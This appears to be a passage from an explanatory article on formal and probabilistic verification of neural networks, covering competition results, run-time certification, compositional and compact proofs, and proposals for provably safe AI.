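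When a network has few inputs, a sound method can be faster than sampling. For N₄,₃ and N₅,₈ in the ACAS Xu table, ε-ProVe took about a minute to compute upper bounds of 3.61% and 4.52% on the violation rate, with 99.9% confidence. Within ten seconds, Boetius and colleagues' algorithm proved lower bounds on the number of safe inputs that imply tighter upper bounds on the violation rate.

Sampling has a clearer advantage on networks too large for sound analysis. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi et al., 2025) applies it to segmentation networks, which label every pixel. It uses conformal inference, which draws samples, scores each by how far its output is from a reference output, and sorts the scores. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, a guide by the developers of the NNV verifier, gives an example with 100,000 samples, where one can be more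 than 99.95% confident that at least 99.99% of new inputs from the same distribution will score below the second-highest sampled score.

Applying this directly gives a box around the outputs that is often too large to be useful. NNV can instead train a small ReLU network to imitate the large one, compute the small network's output set with sound methods, and use sampling only to bound the difference between the two networks' outputs. These differences are much smaller than the outputs, so the final set is tighter. But the guarantee still allows up to one input in 10,000 to produce an output outside that set, and an attacker may be able to find such an input. NNV must also repeat the sampling for each new image.

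### A competition result with an unclear guarantee

NNV's CIFAR-100 results in the 2025 verification competition show why a verifier should report which kind of guarantee it gives. NNV reported 190 of the 200 queries as proved, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 queries received both answers.

Kaulen and colleagues scored the results in two ways. When a counterexample had to violate the property exactly on the organisers' machine, NNV lost no points and came first on this benchmark with 1,900. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, 19 of its proofs counted as wrong and its score fell to −1,140, the lowest of the five tools.

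The published descriptions don't establish whether these answers came from the probabilistic method. Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV included it and chose its methods according to the benchmark. VeriVITAL's *VNN-COMP & ARCH-COMP* describes 100 random tests followed by set-based analysis, and doesn't mention conformal inference. There is indirect evidence that the probabilistic method was used. NNV proved none of the TinyImageNet queries, which involve a network of similar size, so its set-based analysis alone is unlikely to explain 190 proofs on CIFAR-100.

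If the answers were probabilistic, the 19 conflicts would not necessarily contradict the guarantee, because a counterexample can occupy a tiny part of the ball. The mistake would be to count a probabilistic answer as a proof. SobolBox, another entrant, is a clearer case because it searches for violations with evenly spread samples, and its developer describes its "proved" answers as high-confidence but unsound. With the small tolerance, the organisers counted 437 of its results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

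### Checking each input as it arrives

A system doesn't need a proof for every possible input in advance if it can certify each input it receives. When an image arrives, the program tries to prove that the label stays the same within a radius ε of that image. The system uses the label if the proof succeeds and otherwise falls back on, for example, a slower controller, a human operator or a safe stop.

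Certifying each input as it arrives, and rejecting any that fail, protects against an attacker who has already changed the image by at most ε. If the altered image is certified, the original lies in the certified ball around it, so the network gives both the same label. The combined system also has a form of global robustness, because it never accepts two inputs within ε of each other and gives them different labels. This is possible even near decision boundaries because the system rejects inputs close to them. The guarantee holds over the whole domain as long as the certifier is sound, even though nobody has analysed the whole domain in advance.

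The certificate doesn't show that the label is correct. An image of a lorry that the network confidently classifies as sky can pass the check, and so can a meaningless image. An attacker can also push inputs towards a decision boundary to trigger the fallback repeatedly, which is dangerous if the fallback is stopping a car on a motorway.

A run-time check can also reject many correctly labelled inputs. For the CIFAR-10 competition network at a radius of 8/255, these rejections would have made up 21.7% of all test images, which is the gap between the network's clean and certified accuracy. The verifier also had up to 1,000 seconds per image, far too long for a moving vehicle. Lipschitz certificates are much faster, but they need specially trained networks.

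For a controller with few inputs, engineers can do most of the verification beforehand, store the boxes where the property was proved, and have the system check whether its current state lies in one of them. If the system's states are spread evenly over the region, the proved share of the region indicates how often the fallback will be needed. Marzari and colleagues suggest similarly using a list of violations as a shield that blocks unsafe actions.

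### Proofs that use a network's structure

Compositional verification divides a proof into parts. Suppose the first half of a network maps every input in the region X to a value in a set M, and the second half gives an acceptable output for every value in M. Then the whole network is safe on X. If each half has 20 unstable ReLUs, searching the halves separately involves at most 2 × 2²⁰ (about two million) activation patterns, compared with up to 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) for the whole network.

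Choosing M is difficult. If M is too large, it contains values that no input produces, and the second proof may fail on those. For the two-ReLU network on the unit square, using a box around the first layer's outputs as M gives the same loose upper bound of 3 as the crudest relaxation. A more precise M captures how the two outputs vary together but is harder to compute. Kaulen and colleagues list work on such "assume-guarantee" reasoning among the publications behind NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025.

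Compositional verification can separate a camera from a controller in the same way. A verifier might prove that an aircraft stays on the taxiway if its estimated position is never wrong by more than a metre. That proof has few inputs and can cover the whole state space. The camera network's accuracy on every runway image still has to be proved, and nobody knows how to state that claim formally.

Another approach is to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs, instead of proving that it never errs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) did this for 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each was trained to output the largest number in a list. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, a program can measure the accuracy exactly by running the network on all 64⁴ (about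 16.8 million) inputs. With ten numbers, there are about 10¹⁸ inputs, which is too many to run.

A compact proof replaces most of these runs with an argument about the weights. Roughly, the transformers attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof can bound how strongly the network favours the largest number over each smaller one by examining two or three numbers at a time, and 64 values form only 262,144 ordered triples. The proof then counts the inputs for which these bounds guarantee the right answer.

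Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs required a better understanding of how the network worked, and more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the small errors that no explanation accounted for. A short proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way, much as a relaxation has to assume the worst case at each unstable ReLU.

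In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran in about a third of the time needed to test every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. These guarantees cover the whole input domain, but each task has a finite set of inputs and a correct answer defined by a short formula.

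### Hopes for safety proofs of advanced AI

Some researchers want to base the safety of much more capable systems on proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes combining a mathematical model of how a system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that AI could find the proofs. Nobody would have to trust that AI, because a simple program can check its proofs.

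These proposals don't necessarily require a proof about a huge network over all its inputs. A system could instead be required to prove each plan safe before carrying it out, which resembles the run-time check above. It could also write an ordinary program for the task, which a verifier could check instead of the network. Either approach makes the region or the system being verified much smaller.

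*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) responds that a proof applies to a mathematical model and not directly to the physical world. Guarantees about people, living organisms or whole societies would need far better models and more detailed measurements of their current state than anyone has, and a better search for proofs wouldn't provide these.

Proponents can allow for this uncertainty by using a model that includes many ways the world might behave, or by proving only a bound on the probability of harm. But the more possibilities the model includes, the more situations the proof has to cover, so fewer useful plans will pass. A probability bound, like the one for demographic parity, is only as reliable as the distribution it assumes. The approach is therefore most promising for narrow tasks with well-understood physics, such as keeping a power grid within its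 limits, and least promising where the specification would have to define harm to people in general.
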